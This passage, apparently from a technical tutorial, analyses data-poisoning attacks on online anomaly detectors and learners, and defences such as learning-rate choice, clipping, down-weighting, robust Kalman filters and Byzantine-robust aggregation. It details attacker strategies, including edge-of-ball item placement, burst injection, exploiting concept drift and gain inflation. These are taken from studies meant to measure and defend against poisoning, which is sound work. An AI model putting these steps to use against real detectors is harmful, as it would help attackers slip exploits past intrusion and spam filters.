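Here c<sub>0</sub> is the mean before the attack, c<sub>i</sub> is the mean after i attack items, and a is the unit vector from c<sub>0</sub> towards the target. D is the mean's displacement in that direction only, in units of the radius. If the target lies 3 radii from the starting mean, the attacker needs a displacement of 2, because the detector accepts the target once the mean is within one radius of it.

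### Where the attacker places each item

Suppose the detector starts with n genuine items and keeps everything it accepts. The i-th attack item, x<sub>i</sub>, brings the total to n + i, so its weight in the new mean is 1/(n + i):

$$c_i=c_{i-1}+\frac{1}{n+i}\,(x_i-c_{i-1})$$

The mean moves towards the new item by a small fraction of the distance between them. That distance cannot exceed r, or the detector refuses the item. The attacker gains most by using the whole distance and pointing it straight at the target, which means placing the item on the edge of the ball:

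$$x_i=c_{i-1}+r\,a$$

Each such item raises D by exactly 1/(n + i). The attacker never gains by holding back, since the ball keeps its size as it moves and the next item's weight does not depend on where the mean is. The total displacement is the sum of these steps, which is slightly smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i:

$$D_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\;\le\;\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

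Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e<sup>D</sup> − 1) items. With 1,000 genuine items, a displacement of 2 takes about 6,400 attack items, and a displacement of 3 takes about 19,000. The attack slows down because each attack item the detector stores reduces how far the next one can move the mean.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the same exponential bound and also considers a detector that retrains in rounds. All the items accepted in a round must fall inside the current ball, so the mean moves by less than one radius per round, however many items the attacker adds. For a detector that starts with 1,000 genuine items, the paper's reasoning implies that an attacker can never move the mean by two radii in two rounds. Doing so in four rounds takes 15,000 attack items, enough to double the data set in each round and so move the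 mean by half a radius each time. Retraining less often therefore makes the detector harder to move, but it also delays learning from genuine changes.

### What forgetting gives the attacker

A detector that keeps everything becomes slower with age. If it has learned from 100,000 items and the genuine data then shift, it needs another 100,000 items to move halfway to the new mean. Kloft and Laskov point out that this defeats the main purpose of learning online. The usual remedy is to give recent data a fixed weight, as if the detector stored only n items:

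$$c_i=c_{i-1}+\frac{1}{n}\,(x_i-c_{i-1})$$

This is the update that moved the estimate of links per message in the spam example, with a learning rate of 1/n. The best attack is still to place every item on the edge, but each one now raises the displacement D by 1/n, however many came before it, so D is i/n after i attack items.

| Displacement wanted | Attack items needed if 1,000 genuine items stay in memory | Attack items needed with a window of 1,000 |
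|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The detector can keep adapting because the weight of each new item stays constant. With a window of 1,000, about 690 items centered on a new genuine mean move the detector halfway there, whether it has been running for a day or a year, as long as the items fall inside the ball. An attacker's items get the same weight, and the detector gradually discards the genuine data that held the mean in place.

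The length of the window therefore affects security as well as learning. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, but when an attacker controls the whole stream, a longer window slows the attack and genuine learning by the same factor. Lengthening the window to 10,000 raises the number of attack items needed for a displacement of 2 from 2,000 to 20,000, and the number of genuine items the detector needs to get halfway through a real change from about 690 to about 6,900.

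The first row of the table shows that a long memory has less than its usual advantage when the target is just outside the ball. Keeping all the data then increases the attacker's effort by less than a tenth. All the exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested were this close to the ball.

A smaller acceptance radius also increases the number of items an attacker needs. Suppose the target is 3 units from the mean. The attacker must move the mean by 2 radii if the radius is 1, and by 5 radii if it is 0.5. With a window of 1,000 items, the smaller radius raises the number needed from 2,000 to 5,000. If the detector keeps all its data, the number rises from about 6,400 to about 147,000. However, a smaller radius causes more false rejections.

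The attacker's progress is still linear if the model forgets by dropping the oldest item or a random one. Kloft and Laskov simulated another rule, dropping the stored item nearest to the new one, which should hardly move the mean because the new item replaces a similar one. In their simulations, with 100 stored items and between 2 and 100 features, the attack was slow but still linear when there were few features, and faster than against the simple window when there were many.

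Under this rule, the gain from each attack item depends on how far the new item is from the one it replaces. With many dimensions, even nearest neighbours are far apart. A rough estimate in the paper puts the distance at n<sup>−1/d</sup> of the radius for n items and d features. For 100 items, that is 0.1 with 2 features and about 0.95 with 100 features, so with 100 features the more careful rule barely reduces the attacker's gain.

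### An attacker who controls only part of the data

So far, every new item has come from the attacker. Usually, genuine data also arrive and pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov model this mix by having each item come from the attacker with probability ν, the attacker's share. The genuine items all lie within one radius of the starting mean, and their average is that mean. For now, the detector accepts all of them.

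An attack item moves the mean 1/n of a radius towards the target. A genuine item moves it back, on average, by 1/n of the displacement so far. The expected displacement, written E(D), therefore changes as follows:

$$E(D_{i+1})=E(D_i)+\frac{1}{n}\Big[\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big]$$

The attacker's push is the same size at every step, while the pull of the genuine data grows with the displacement. When the two are equal, progress stops. Setting the bracket to zero gives the limit:

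$$E(D_i)\le\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the model by an expected distance of at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to 0.25 radii with 20% of the data and to one full radius with 50%. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, under which an attacker can eventually move the model any distance.

The limit does not depend on the window length n, so a longer window slows the attacker down but does not reduce the displacement the attacker can eventually expect. With a 5% attack share and a window of 1,000 items, the mean covers half the distance to the limit in about 730 items, counting both genuine and attack items. With a window of 10,000, it takes about 7,300 items, and the limit is still 0.053.

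Window length does affect how far chance can move the mean from its expected position. Kloft and Laskov also prove a bound on the variance. For a 5% share in a long attack, the standard deviation is at most about 0.024 with a window of 1,000 and about 0.075 with a window of 100. With the shorter window, chance movement could therefore exceed the attacker's expected gain. An attacker may need the detector to accept the target only once, so a very short window is risky even when the expected displacement is small. Kloft and Laskov also ran ten simulations of 500,000 steps with a window of 100,000, and the displacement closely followed the predicted curve.

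Turned round, the formula gives the share an attacker needs to reach a displacement D:

$$\nu=\frac{D}{1+D}$$

An older result has the same form. Barreno and colleagues cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, in general, a learner can keep its error rate down to ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training data.

### Stopping when false alarms rise

The limit above assumes that the detector accepts every genuine item, wherever the mean has moved. In practice, as the ball moves towards the target, the genuine items farthest from the target begin to fall outside the ball. These items would have pulled the mean back hardest, so rejecting them lets the attacker move the mean faster, and more genuine items then fall outside.

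Kloft and Laskov's answer is to watch the false-alarm rate, which here is the share of genuine items that the detector refuses. If it exceeds a chosen level α, the system stops learning and reloads a safe earlier state. An attacker who wants to keep going must therefore stay below α, which limits the damage in two ways. The detector still accepts at least 1 − α of the genuine items, so most of their pull remains. The loss of the others can tilt the average of the genuine data towards the target by at most α, because no genuine item lies more than one radius from the starting mean. In the worst case, the push and the pull balance when

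$$\nu+(1-\nu)\,\alpha=(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)\,D$$

which gives the new limit:

$$E(D_i)\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

If an attacker supplies 5% of the data and α is 1%, the limit is 0.063, up from 0.053 when the detector accepts all genuine data. With α at 10%, the limit would be 0.17. The stop on learning therefore needs to trigger at a low α, but Kloft and Laskov (2012) warn that setting α too low would switch learning off almost permanently.

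To find a workable level, they mixed normal web requests with attack items and measured false alarms on 500 genuine requests they had set aside. They recorded the highest rate during 10,000 steps, repeated the test ten times, and concluded that 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. That is two or three requests out of 500, so the measurement is coarse. For live use, they suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, and learning from it only once the system has enough to estimate the rate reliably.

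The researchers knew that the 500 requests were genuine. A live system needs its own trusted reference to identify false alarms. If it counted all alarms instead, an attacker could trigger the stop by sending junk that the detector rejects, which would prevent the system from learning anything.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at the German research institute Fraunhofer FIRST and drew a random sample of 2,950 benign ones. They used Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, to generate 69 attack instances from 20 classes of exploit, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

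In one experiment, the attacker controlled all the new data. The detector started with 250 benign requests, had a radius that excluded 0.1% of them, and dropped the nearest stored request whenever it accepted a new one. For each of the 20 classes, the researchers built a poisoning attack to get one exploit accepted. Every attack succeeded after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or at most about 88.

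Progress was linear, as the theory predicts, but only about half as fast as i/n. Real requests restrict the attacker because many points on the edge of the ball do not correspond to any valid sequence of bytes, and finding the closest valid sequence is computationally very hard. The researchers worked around this by joining pieces of existing requests in suitable proportions and hid the result in a part of the request that the server ignores. These requests can be long, which might expose the attacker.

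They then calculated how much of the traffic an attacker would need if genuine requests kept arriving. For each class they took 1,000 benign requests, measured how far the exploit lay beyond the edge of the ball, and put that distance into the formula D/(1 + D). Five of the 20 results show the range:

| Exploit | Distance beyond the edge, in radii | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin Overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
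| AWStats ConfigDir Execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| Pajax Execute | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Fifteen of the 20 classes need between 13% and 15.2%. The paper's text gives the range as 5% to 20%, but none of its calculated values exceeds 15.2%. The lowest figure matters most for a defender whose server is vulnerable to several exploits, because the attacker can choose the exploit closest to normal traffic.

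Simulated attacks closely matched these figures. For the WebDAV exploit, an attack with 14% of the traffic failed and one with 16% succeeded. For the ALT-N exploit, an attack with 4.5% of the traffic failed and one with 6% succeeded.

Kloft and Laskov argue that generating this much traffic would be very expensive on a highly visible site, but it would be much cheaper on a quiet one. The traffic they recorded averages about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would need to add only about 850 requests a day to reach a 5.5% share, or about 2,600 to reach 15.2%. One computer can easily send that many. With a 6% share and a window of 1,000, the formula predicts that the ALT-N attack would succeed after about 2,500 requests in total, or roughly four hours of that traffic. A limit on the attacker's share of traffic therefore protects a busy site more than a quiet one.

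### When the assumptions fail

The proofs cover only this type of detector, including versions that use kernel functions, which let a simple ball represent a complicated region of the original data. They require the radius to stay fixed. Kloft and Laskov justify this by noting that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at alarms, and that attackers could also poison a rule for updating it automatically.

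The limit on displacement also assumes that attack items arrive at random among genuine ones. If an attacker sends them all at once, no genuine items arrive in between to pull the mean back. With a window of 1,000, a burst of 180 items on the edge moves the mean by 0.18, enough for any exploit in the experiments. Those 180 requests are only about 1.2% of a day's traffic at the institute, and an attacker with a steady 1.2% share could expect a displacement of just 0.012. With a window of 10,000, the same burst would move the mean by only 0.018. Shuffling a day's stored data before learning from them would also reduce the shift by spreading the burst out.

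For an adaptive system, the most important assumption is that the mean of the genuine data does not move. In the simulated attacks, the researchers drew normal requests at random from a fixed pool, so the assumption held by design. The close match between their results and the theory is therefore no evidence about what happens under concept drift, yet the researchers note that network traffic changes with the time of day.

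If the genuine mean moves, the detector follows it, and the limit of ν/(1 − ν) applies to the distance from the new mean. Suppose normal traffic shifts by 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit and stays there. The attacker then has to move the detector only the remaining 0.079 radii, so the share of training data they need to control falls from 15.2% to about 7.3%. A shift of the same size towards the ALT-N exploit would make the detector accept that exploit without any poisoned data. A real shift is unlikely to point exactly at an exploit, but any movement in that direction helps the attacker.

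A large, sudden change causes a different failure. If a site installs new software and its genuine requests move by more than two radii, they all fall outside the ball. The detector then rejects them and accepts only the attacker's items, so displacement grows as i/n again, even if the attacker sends just 5% of the traffic.

The false-alarm stop would interrupt this attack, but the safe state it reloads is the mean from before the change, so the detector would keep rejecting the site's genuine requests. If the detector capped the effect of distant items instead of rejecting them, the mean could slowly follow the change. A detector that rejects them needs someone to check the new traffic and retrain it on that traffic.

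## Limiting an update instead of refusing it

A detector that refuses every distant item can lose track of genuine data after a sudden change. Clipping and down-weighting let it keep learning. Clipping caps the size of the update an item causes, and down-weighting makes an item count for less as its acceptance score rises.

### One estimate under four rules

Suppose a system estimates a single number, such as the usual reading of a sensor. The estimate, m, starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the limit is 3. The acceptance score of a new item x is its distance from m. If r stands for the difference x − m, every rule has the form

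$$m_{\text{new}} = m + 0.1\,\psi(r)$$

and the rules differ only in the function ψ (the Greek letter psi):

| Rule | ψ(r) up to a distance of 3 | ψ(r) beyond 3 | Movement caused by an item at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | r | r | 1 |
| Refusal | r | 0 | 0 |
| Clipping | r | 3 or −3 | 0.3 |
| Down-weighting | r/(1 + r²/9) | r/(1 + r²/9) | 0.08 |

Under down-weighting, an item at a distance of 3 gets half its full weight, and one at a distance of 10 gets about 8%. Ordinary items lose some weight too, so an item at a distance of 1.5 gets 80%.

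If the true level then jumps to 10 and every genuine item is 10, a system that refuses outliers will reject them all, because each is 10 away from an estimate that never moves. Random variation would hardly help, since with a standard deviation of 1, only about one in 800 billion genuine items would fall within 3 of the old estimate. After a smaller jump, to 4, about 16% would still be accepted and the estimate would follow.

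Clipping moves the estimate by 0.3 per item and narrows the gap to 3 in 24 items, after which it learns at the normal speed. The unlimited rule needs 12 items to get that far. Down-weighting needs 63 because it starts very slowly and speeds up only as the gap narrows.

Suppose instead that the true level stays at 0 and an attacker controls 5% of the items. Under refusal, the attacker places each item exactly 3 above the estimate. Under clipping, any item at least that far above it has the same effect. The ν/(1 − ν) bound therefore limits the expected shift under both rules to 0.053 × 3, or about 0.16. Under down-weighting, ψ never exceeds 1.5, which halves that bound. Without a limit, items at 1,000 pull the estimate to about 50, and items at 2,000 pull it to about 100.

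Corrupted data can also come from a broken sensor that reports 1,000 in 5% of cases:

| Rule | Items needed to close the gap from 10 to 3 | Long-run shift from a 5% attacker | Long-run shift from 5% errors at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | no bound | 50 |
| Refusal | never | 0.16 | 0 |
| Clipping | 24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Down-weighting | 63 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |

The last column shows the drawback of clipping. Each absurd reading from the broken sensor still causes the largest update the cap allows, whereas refusal prevents those readings from causing any update.

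Down-weighting looks like the best compromise in this table, but it can fail when an attack coincides with a genuine change. Genuine items very far from the estimate have almost no pull on it, while the attacker can place items at a distance of 3, where the pull is strongest. If the true level jumps by more than about 114, an attacker with 5% of the data can stop the estimate from ever following. Under clipping, the attacker would need half of the data to do that. After a jump to 10, an attacker with 5% can only lengthen the recovery under clipping from 24 items to about 26.

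### Influence functions

Statisticians describe these differences with the influence function, which measures how much a tiny amount of contamination at one point shifts an estimate. Let T(F) be the estimate for data with distribution F, and replace a small share ε of the data with copies of the value x:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

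Here δ<sub>x</sub> is the distribution that always gives x. For the rules above, the influence function is proportional to ψ. When genuine items lie close to 0, a small share ε of items at distance r shifts the long-run estimate by about εψ(r). For clipping and a 5% share, this approximation gives 0.15, slightly below the exact 0.16, because it is less accurate for larger shares.

The influence function of a plain average is a straight line, so one item can move the average by any amount. Clipping has the influence function that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, which rises in a straight line and then stays flat. A redescending influence function rises and then falls back towards zero, gradually if the system down-weights extreme items and all at once if it refuses them.

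The shape also explains the lock-out. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) point out in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that repeated clipping amounts to gradient descent on the Huber loss. The Huber loss is half the squared distance up to the limit and grows linearly beyond it, so it slopes down towards the data from any distance. The loss behind a redescending rule levels off, so it has little or no slope to move a distant estimate towards the data.

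### The learning rate and the Kalman gain

Clipping and down-weighting hold back suspect items, whereas a lower learning rate holds back all of them. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, works out the rate from two variances. R is the variance of the measurement noise, and Q is the variance of the genuine change between one item and the next. The filter also keeps P, the variance that expresses its uncertainty just before a new item arrives. For a single number, the steps are

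$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad m_{\text{new}}=m+K(x-m),\qquad P_{\text{next}}=(1-K)P+Q$$

K is the Kalman gain, and it does the job of the learning rate. If the true level never changes, Q is 0 and the gain shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, as in a detector that keeps everything. Otherwise the gain settles at the value where

$$\frac{Q}{R}=\frac{K^2}{1-K}$$

A gain of 0.1 is right when the level typically changes by about 10% of the noise's standard deviation from one item to the next, and a gain of 0.5 is right when it changes by about 70%. Choosing a learning rate therefore means making an assumption about how fast the world changes compared with how noisy the data are.

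The Kalman filter's gain does not depend on the measurement, so one wild measurement can move the estimate any distance. In *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024) make the gain depend on the measurement by dividing the noise variance R by a suspect measurement's weight. A measurement with a weight of 8% gets about 12 times the usual noise variance, so the filter treats it as very poor. One of their weights has the same formula as the down-weighting rule above. Another is 1 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it, so the filter refuses measurements past the threshold.

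They measure influence by how much one corrupted item changes the filter's probability distribution for the unknown quantity. They prove that, for the standard Kalman filter, influence grows without limit as the item becomes more extreme. It stays bounded with both of their weights. In a tracking example, influence peaked higher under refusal than under down-weighting, just inside the refusal threshold. The running example shows the same pattern, with peaks of 3 for refusal and 1.5 for down-weighting.

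Down-weighting also works better inside a Kalman filter than with a fixed learning rate. When the filter gives an item little weight, the filter's uncertainty P hardly falls and then grows by Q, which raises the gain for the next item. With a starting gain of 0.1, the filter narrows the gap from 10 to 3 in 32 items, compared with 63 at a fixed learning rate. A filter that refuses the items never closes the gap, because a weight of zero cancels any gain. The equations suggest that an attacker could exploit the rising gain by sending 20 absurd items that the filter ignores, which would raise the gain for the next ordinary-looking item from 0.1 to 0.25.

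Duran-Martin and colleagues tested random errors rather than deliberate attacks. In 500 simulations of a moving object, they centred 5% of the measurements on twice the true position. Down-weighting and refusal both tracked the object well, but refusal wrongly skipped about 7% of the updates and produced more runs with large errors. Both methods took about as long as the standard filter, while two earlier robust filters took up to 5.3 times as long.

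They also trained small neural networks online after replacing 10% of the target values with random numbers. On one data set, the typical error was about three times as high with the standard filter as with the down-weighting filter, and about twice as high with gradient descent. A third experiment, on a simplified model of the atmosphere, compared refusal with clipping. Each reading had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being replaced with 100. With the best threshold for each, the two methods did almost equally well, but clipping was more sensitive to a poor choice of threshold because the false readings still contributed to the updates.

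The method assumes that the designer knows R and Q, and the researchers say it does not yet handle sudden jumps in the true state. Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, combines the weights with a method for detecting such changes. Without the weights, the detection method split a noisy signal into too many segments because it treated outliers as changes. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) reuses the weights in a model that also infers which of several regimes the data come from, and warns that outliers can still disrupt the inferred regime even when the parameter updates are robust.

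### Combining a fast learner with a slow one

A designer who cannot settle on one learning rate can run two. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, train a fast classifier and a slow one on the same stream and mix their outputs:

$$f(x)=\lambda f_{\text{fast}}(x)+(1-\lambda) f_{\text{slow}}(x)$$

The system adjusts the weight λ by gradient descent to reduce the mixture's loss on a separate validation set. It keeps λ between 0.08 and 0.92 so that neither classifier drops out and the mixture can respond when conditions change.

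The test used handwritten digits, learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001, and a validation set of 200 clean examples. Before the attack, λ was 0.92 and the fast classifier dominated. When an attacker began supplying 17% of the data, λ gradually fell to 0.08, and the slow classifier took over and reduced the damage. After the attack ended and the fast classifier recovered, λ returned to 0.92. Neither classifier ever refused an item, so the mixture could not get stuck rejecting new data.

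With these two rates and clipping at 3, a burst of 100 attack items would move the running example's fast estimate by 30 and its slow estimate by 0.03. An attacker who steadily supplied 5% of the data would eventually shift both estimates by 0.16, so switching learners would not help.

Like RONI, the mixture depends on a trusted reference, which can become outdated. Collinge and colleagues mention a rolling window of recent data as an alternative, but an attacker can poison that too. They call their results preliminary.

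The same paper tests refusal, in which the system skips an item if the current classifier gives its label a probability below 0.1. An attack meant to make the classifier confuse sixes with nines raised the rate of that error from 12% to 25%, and refusal removed the effect entirely. The researchers expect refusal to work against aggressive attackers and to push others towards subtler, more persistent attacks.

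### How a participant's history exposes small pushes

Small, persistent pushes are a particular problem in distributed training, where many participants compute updates from their own data and a server combines them. Each update is a gradient calculated from a few examples, so honest updates vary widely by chance. A malicious participant, which researchers call Byzantine, can hide a small push within that variation and repeat it every round.

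*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that no rule can fully overcome this if it handles each round separately. Some error remains however long training lasts, and it grows with the share of malicious participants and the variance of honest updates. The paper proposes a two-part solution.

First, each participant sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest gradient g<sub>i</sub>:

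$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta\,m_i$$

With β at 0.99, the running average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. Suppose a malicious participant adds a push of half a standard deviation in the same direction every round. Nobody can distinguish it from noise in a single round. In a plain average of 100 gradients, the honest noise shrinks to a tenth of its original size because chance errors cancel, but the push keeps its full size. The push is then five times the standard deviation of the averaged noise, so the attacker has to make it much smaller to stay hidden.

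The server then combines the averages with centred clipping. It starts from v, the combined update of the previous round, and limits how far each participant can pull it:

$$v \leftarrow v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

This applies the clipping rule from the running example to n participants at once, with the radius τ as the limit, so no participant can move v by more than τ/n.

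Clipping also preserves rare but genuine data better than rules that use a middle value, such as the median. If honest values are equally often 1 and −1, their average is 0, but the median of an odd number of them is always 1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues showed the same problem on handwritten digits without any attacker. They made one digit account for half of the images, another for a quarter, and so on. Models trained with several median-like rules learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy, but those trained with centred clipping did not have this problem.

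In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 5 of the 25 participants were malicious, except in one type of attack, where 11 were. Momentum generally improved every combining rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all the experiments, and against the two attacks designed to hide small pushes, it performed almost as well as training without attackers. The formal guarantee is much weaker, because it covers at most 10% malicious participants and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, which the researchers did not try to reduce.

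The method also requires participants to have stable identities. If different participants can be malicious in each round, their histories no longer distinguish them from honest ones, and the impossibility result applies again. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. This would be harder with a public spam filter, since an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

### Choosing the clipping radius

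The radius should match the spread of honest updates, so it should shrink when momentum reduces that spread. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply it by 1 − β. When they tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum, accuracy hardly changed. A very large radius turns the method into plain averaging, so accuracy may have held steady only because the attacks did not depend on very large updates.

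The clipping radius mattered more in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping* (2025), where the accuracy of ordinary clipped training fell sharply when the radius was small. Adding error feedback, which compensates in later rounds for what clipping removed, avoided this loss. The paper is about privacy, though, and error feedback could also restore what clipping removed from an attacker's update.

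*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) uses a simple case to show another weakness of a fixed radius. All honest participants send 0 and the malicious ones send half the radius, so the server clips nothing. If 5 of 25 participants are malicious, the result is off by a tenth of the radius. An ideal rule would make no error here, because the honest participants all agree.

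*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses two bounds to reduce the influence that crude outliers keep after clipping. It shrinks any update above the larger bound to the smaller one, so an extreme update has less effect than a moderately large one. The smaller bound is the size of the smallest update received. If one participant sends an update close to zero, the rule shrinks every update above the larger bound to almost nothing, which is nearly the same as refusing it.

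Clipping can help even when attackers briefly outnumber honest participants, which may happen if only a few take part in each round. In *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), the attackers waited for such a round and then sent an update that would return the model to its starting point. Training never converged without clipping. Clipping limited how much the attackers could undo in each round, and training reached the correct solution. Other attacks might harm clipping more than methods without it, according to the thesis.

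The clipping radius in the original proof depends on the variance of honest updates, which the server cannot calculate without knowing who is honest. Gaucher and colleagues instead set the radius from each update's distance to the server's current estimate. If at most f participants are malicious, the radius is the 2f-th largest distance. With 25 participants and f = 4, the server clips the seven most distant updates, at least three of which are honest. It then recalculates the distances and repeats the process a few times.

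This rule gives a useful guarantee for training as long as fewer than a fifth of the participants are malicious. The trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values, gives the same kind of guarantee only if fewer than about one in 25 are malicious. But the designer still has to supply f. If f is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the server clips more honest updates than it needs to.

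## What can be guaranteed when the amount of corruption is unknown

Many of the rules described so far need an estimate of how much of the data is corrupted. The cost rule uses the corrupted share p, and the adaptive clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues needs the number of malicious participants. Designers seldom know either figure. Some methods work without such an estimate, and researchers have calculated how much worse they perform as a result.

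### Guessing the contamination fraction

The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of the data that is corrupted, whatever the cause. If one attacker supplies all the corrupted data, ε equals the attacker's share, ν. In the standard model, which goes back to Huber (1964), each item comes from the genuine distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε.

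The trimmed mean shows why the fraction of corrupted data matters. It discards an assumed share of the values from each end and averages the rest. Suppose ten messages labelled as legitimate contain 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 16, 100 and 100 links. The two with 100 links are mislabelled, the one with 16 is a genuine newsletter, and the eight genuine messages average 5 links.

| Assumed fraction | Values averaged | Trimmed mean |
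|---|---|---|
| 0% | all ten | 24 |
| 10% | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 16, 100 | 17.1 |
| 20% | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 16 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.75 |
| 40% | 4, 4 | 4 |

If the guess is too low, a false value stays in and can make the error arbitrarily large. If the false messages had contained 1,000 links each, the 10% guess would have given about 130. A guess that is too high does less damage, but it discards the newsletter, which is the first sign of a genuine change if more newsletters are coming. Even the correct guess gives 5.7 instead of 5, because it removes two low genuine values along with the two false ones.

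### Trying several fractions

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) starts from an estimator that assumes a maximum fraction β of corrupted data. The estimate x<sub>β</sub> is within a known distance f(β) of the true value if the assumption holds, but can be arbitrarily far off if it doesn't. Because f(β) grows with β, guarding against more corruption means accepting a larger possible error.

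They run the estimator at many levels. All the levels at or above the true fraction give estimates close to the truth, so these estimates must also be close to each other. The method chooses the lowest level whose estimate agrees with the estimate at every higher level, where agreement means

$$|x_\beta-x_{\beta'}|\le f(\beta)+f(\beta')$$

Statisticians use the same idea, known as Lepski's method, to decide how much to smooth noisy data.

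Suppose the permitted errors in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 5 links at assumed levels of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The estimates at 20%, 30% and 40% agree, but the estimate at 10% differs from the one at 20% by 11.5, and the permitted difference is only 3. The method therefore selects 20% and an average of 5.7, without anyone specifying how many messages were false.

The final error is at most 3f(ε) if ε is among the levels tried. The estimate at the true level agrees with all those above it, so the method never chooses a higher level. The chosen estimate is therefore within 2f(ε) of the estimate at the true level, which is itself within f(ε) of the truth. Another version looks for a point within the permitted error of every estimate from some level upwards. This reduces the factor from 3 to 2, and Jain and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor.

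The other drawback is computing time. Lowering the assumed corruption level from 49% to 0.1% by a factor of 1.1 each time takes about 65 runs. Halving it each time takes about ten, but the nearest level tried may then be almost twice the true fraction.

No method of this kind can guarantee a correct answer when most of the data is corrupted. If six of the ten messages had 100 links and four had about 3, the data would look the same whether the six were false or the four were. Any rule that gave the right answer in one case would give the wrong answer in the other.

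The method also fails if the designer doesn't know how widely genuine values vary, because f usually depends on that spread. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, nine readings in ten are 0 and the tenth is 21. If genuine readings are always 0 and 10% of the data is corrupted, the true mean is 0. If nothing is corrupted and one genuine reading in ten is 21, the true mean is 2.1. A designer who knew either the spread or the corrupted fraction could tell these cases apart. Without either, any estimator will be wrong in at least one of them. The newsletter with 16 links is ambiguous in the same way, on a smaller scale.

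### Regret and a filter for large gradients

These results concern a fixed batch of data. For a system that learns from a stream, researchers usually measure performance by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a fixed model u:

$$R_T(u)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(u)\big]$$

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the loss on item t, θ<sub>t</sub> is the learner's model when the item arrives, and T is the number of items. Regret is usually measured against the best fixed model in hindsight. In online convex optimisation, the losses are bowl-shaped, so following the gradient downhill can't get stuck in a local dip. If no two allowed models are more than D apart and no gradient is larger than G, online gradient descent has regret of order DG√T, so the average regret per item shrinks towards zero as T grows.

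*Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) allows up to k outliers of any size. It measures robust regret, which counts losses only on the genuine items, although the learner doesn't know which items are genuine.

The filter scores each item by the size of its gradient. It keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradients so far, including those of refused items, and refuses any item whose gradient is more than twice as large as the smallest on the list. If there are at most k outliers, at least one gradient on the list must be genuine. The smallest is therefore no larger than G, the size of the largest genuine gradient, so the learner never accepts an item with a gradient larger than 2G.

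The list also lets the filter recover from a sudden change. Suppose k is 2, the list contains 4, 5 and 50, and genuine gradients jump to 30. The first new item changes the list to 5, 30 and 50 and the limit to 10, so the filter rejects the item. The second changes the list to 30, 30 and 50 and the limit to 60, so the filter accepts it. With a fixed limit of 8, the filter would have kept rejecting these items.

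A larger k therefore increases resistance but reduces plasticity. An attacker with more than k items can fill the list and raise the limit at will. But with k at 100, the filter may reject 100 genuine items after a jump before it adjusts, and it also rejects almost all of the first 100 items in the stream.

With online gradient descent, the robust regret is at most

$$2DG\left(\sqrt{T}+2k+\sqrt{k}+2\right)$$

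Half of the term 4DGk comes from accepting outliers and half from refusing genuine items. Each accepted outlier can add up to 2DG by pulling the model the wrong way, while the refused genuine items add about 2DGk in total. The filter can refuse at most k + 1 items with gradients between G/2 and G, another k + 1 between G/4 and G/2, and so on, because each group raises the limit. The combined size of the refused gradients is therefore at most (k + 1)G(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), or 2(k + 1)G.

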